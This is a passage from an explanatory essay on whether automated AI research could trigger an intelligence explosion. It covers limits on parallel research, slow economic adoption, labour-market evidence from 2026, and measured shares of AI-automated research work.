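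AI research cannot be split perfectly into parallel tasks, for two reasons. Some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each experiment finish sooner. The researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions to prioritize. This could be hard for a million researchers, even if each was excellent.

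Trammell grants that machines have large advantages here. A new copy of an AI researcher starts with everything the original knew, and it can read other copies' code and experimental records without years of training. He expects these advantages to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once, so AI researchers could still reach the new ceiling if their number kept multiplying.

Machines could also avoid the ceiling by becoming better individually. One researcher with excellent judgement about which experiment to run next may achieve more than a thousand who try everything, and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. This is probably the best reply to Trammell, who mentions it himself. His ceiling applies to the number of researchers, which is what most models of an intelligence explosion have relied on.

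Machines currently lack variety. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Exact copying helps a discovery spread, but it also makes it less likely that any copy will think of something different. Trammell expects developers to overcome this eventually by training models to differ from one another more than people do.

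Trammell does not claim the ceiling will prevent an explosion. He thinks the ability to divide up research usually kept pace with the number of researchers in the past. But the number of human researchers has grown slowly, so this is weak evidence about a workforce that grows 25-fold a year. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, and recording when the extra agents start mostly duplicating work. Until someone does this on a large scale, estimates of r alone can't show whether automated research would lead to an explosion.

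### How long adoption takes

Even very fast research would change daily life only when people used the results. In the keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that this takes decades. He and Sayash Kapoor had made the argument earlier in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish four stages: better AI methods, products based on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around those products. The last is the slowest, and Narayanan said in July 2026 that it had not really begun, even in software engineering.

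His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave up the system of shafts and belts, put power wherever they needed it and arranged the building around an assembly line. They also had to hire and train workers differently. The change took about 40 years.

The same kind of delay can occur within a single job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was finding out what customers need, planning, testing, and taking responsibility for what the company releases. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer would work only 1.5 times as fast. Unreliability is another obstacle. His group found that AI agents became much more accurate over about two years, but their scores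 for reliability, such as getting the same task right every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

He concludes that no laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. This is convincing for fields such as medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years. But he also relied on the view that AI was nowhere near the great creative leaps of human science, and the proofs of major theorems later in 2026 weaken that part of his case.

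Slow adoption across the economy also doesn't prevent fast progress in AI research. A few companies do most of the frontier research, and they can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately. Unlike the electric motors that factories adopted, AI systems can help plan the reorganisation needed to use them and write the software for it.

Some technologies affect people who never adopt them. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Slow institutions would therefore delay the vaccine without delaying the virus.

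Forethought makes a similar point by imagining that the technological changes of the last century had happened ten times as fast while people stayed the same. It would have been as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If institutions can't keep up with technology, a transition could be more disruptive, even if most offices and factories look much the same during it.

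### Growth, jobs and research speed in 2026

In the economist Robin Hanson's model, which Sandberg summarised, computers at first complement skilled workers and tend to raise demand for them. As machines that can do people's jobs become cheaper, they replace workers, and wages fall with the price of computing. The economy then doubles in months instead of years.

No such transformation had happened by late 2026. Epoch AI reported in August that official statistics had understated growth in the United States by about 0.3 percentage points, because they missed most of the income that Nvidia generates there. It said the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. These are large corrections for a rich country, but they are far smaller than the 100 per cent growth of an economy that doubles in a year. The missing income also comes from designing and selling AI chips, so it is a poor measure of how much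 work the chips do.

Employment had held up in several jobs that seemed especially exposed to AI. Narayanan reported that the number of radiologists had grown since Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade earlier that AI would soon replace them. Employment of translators had stayed roughly stable, although machine translation had been nearly as good as human translation almost ten years earlier. He also found that companies that blamed AI for their layoffs of software engineers were under financial pressure for other reasons.

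These cases count against forecasts that a job disappears as soon as machines can do its main task. They are weaker evidence against Hanson's model, in which machines help workers before replacing them. The crossing-date argument doesn't predict a transformation by 2026 either, because aggregate parity was still years away and, in Forethought's account, machines add little to total effort until shortly before parity.

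Research speed is a better early test, because the feedback loop has to start there. Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In AI research, that share has risen fast. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

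If that 26 per cent took no time and people did everything else at their old speed, the work as a whole would go about 35 per cent faster. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, since people have to check its output. Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They judge that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close.

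Outsiders can't verify this, because a few companies hold most of the evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated and how fast algorithms are improving. They also want companies to disclose how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Without those figures, economists can't separate the effect of more researchers from that of more chips, and estimates of r will remain uncertain.
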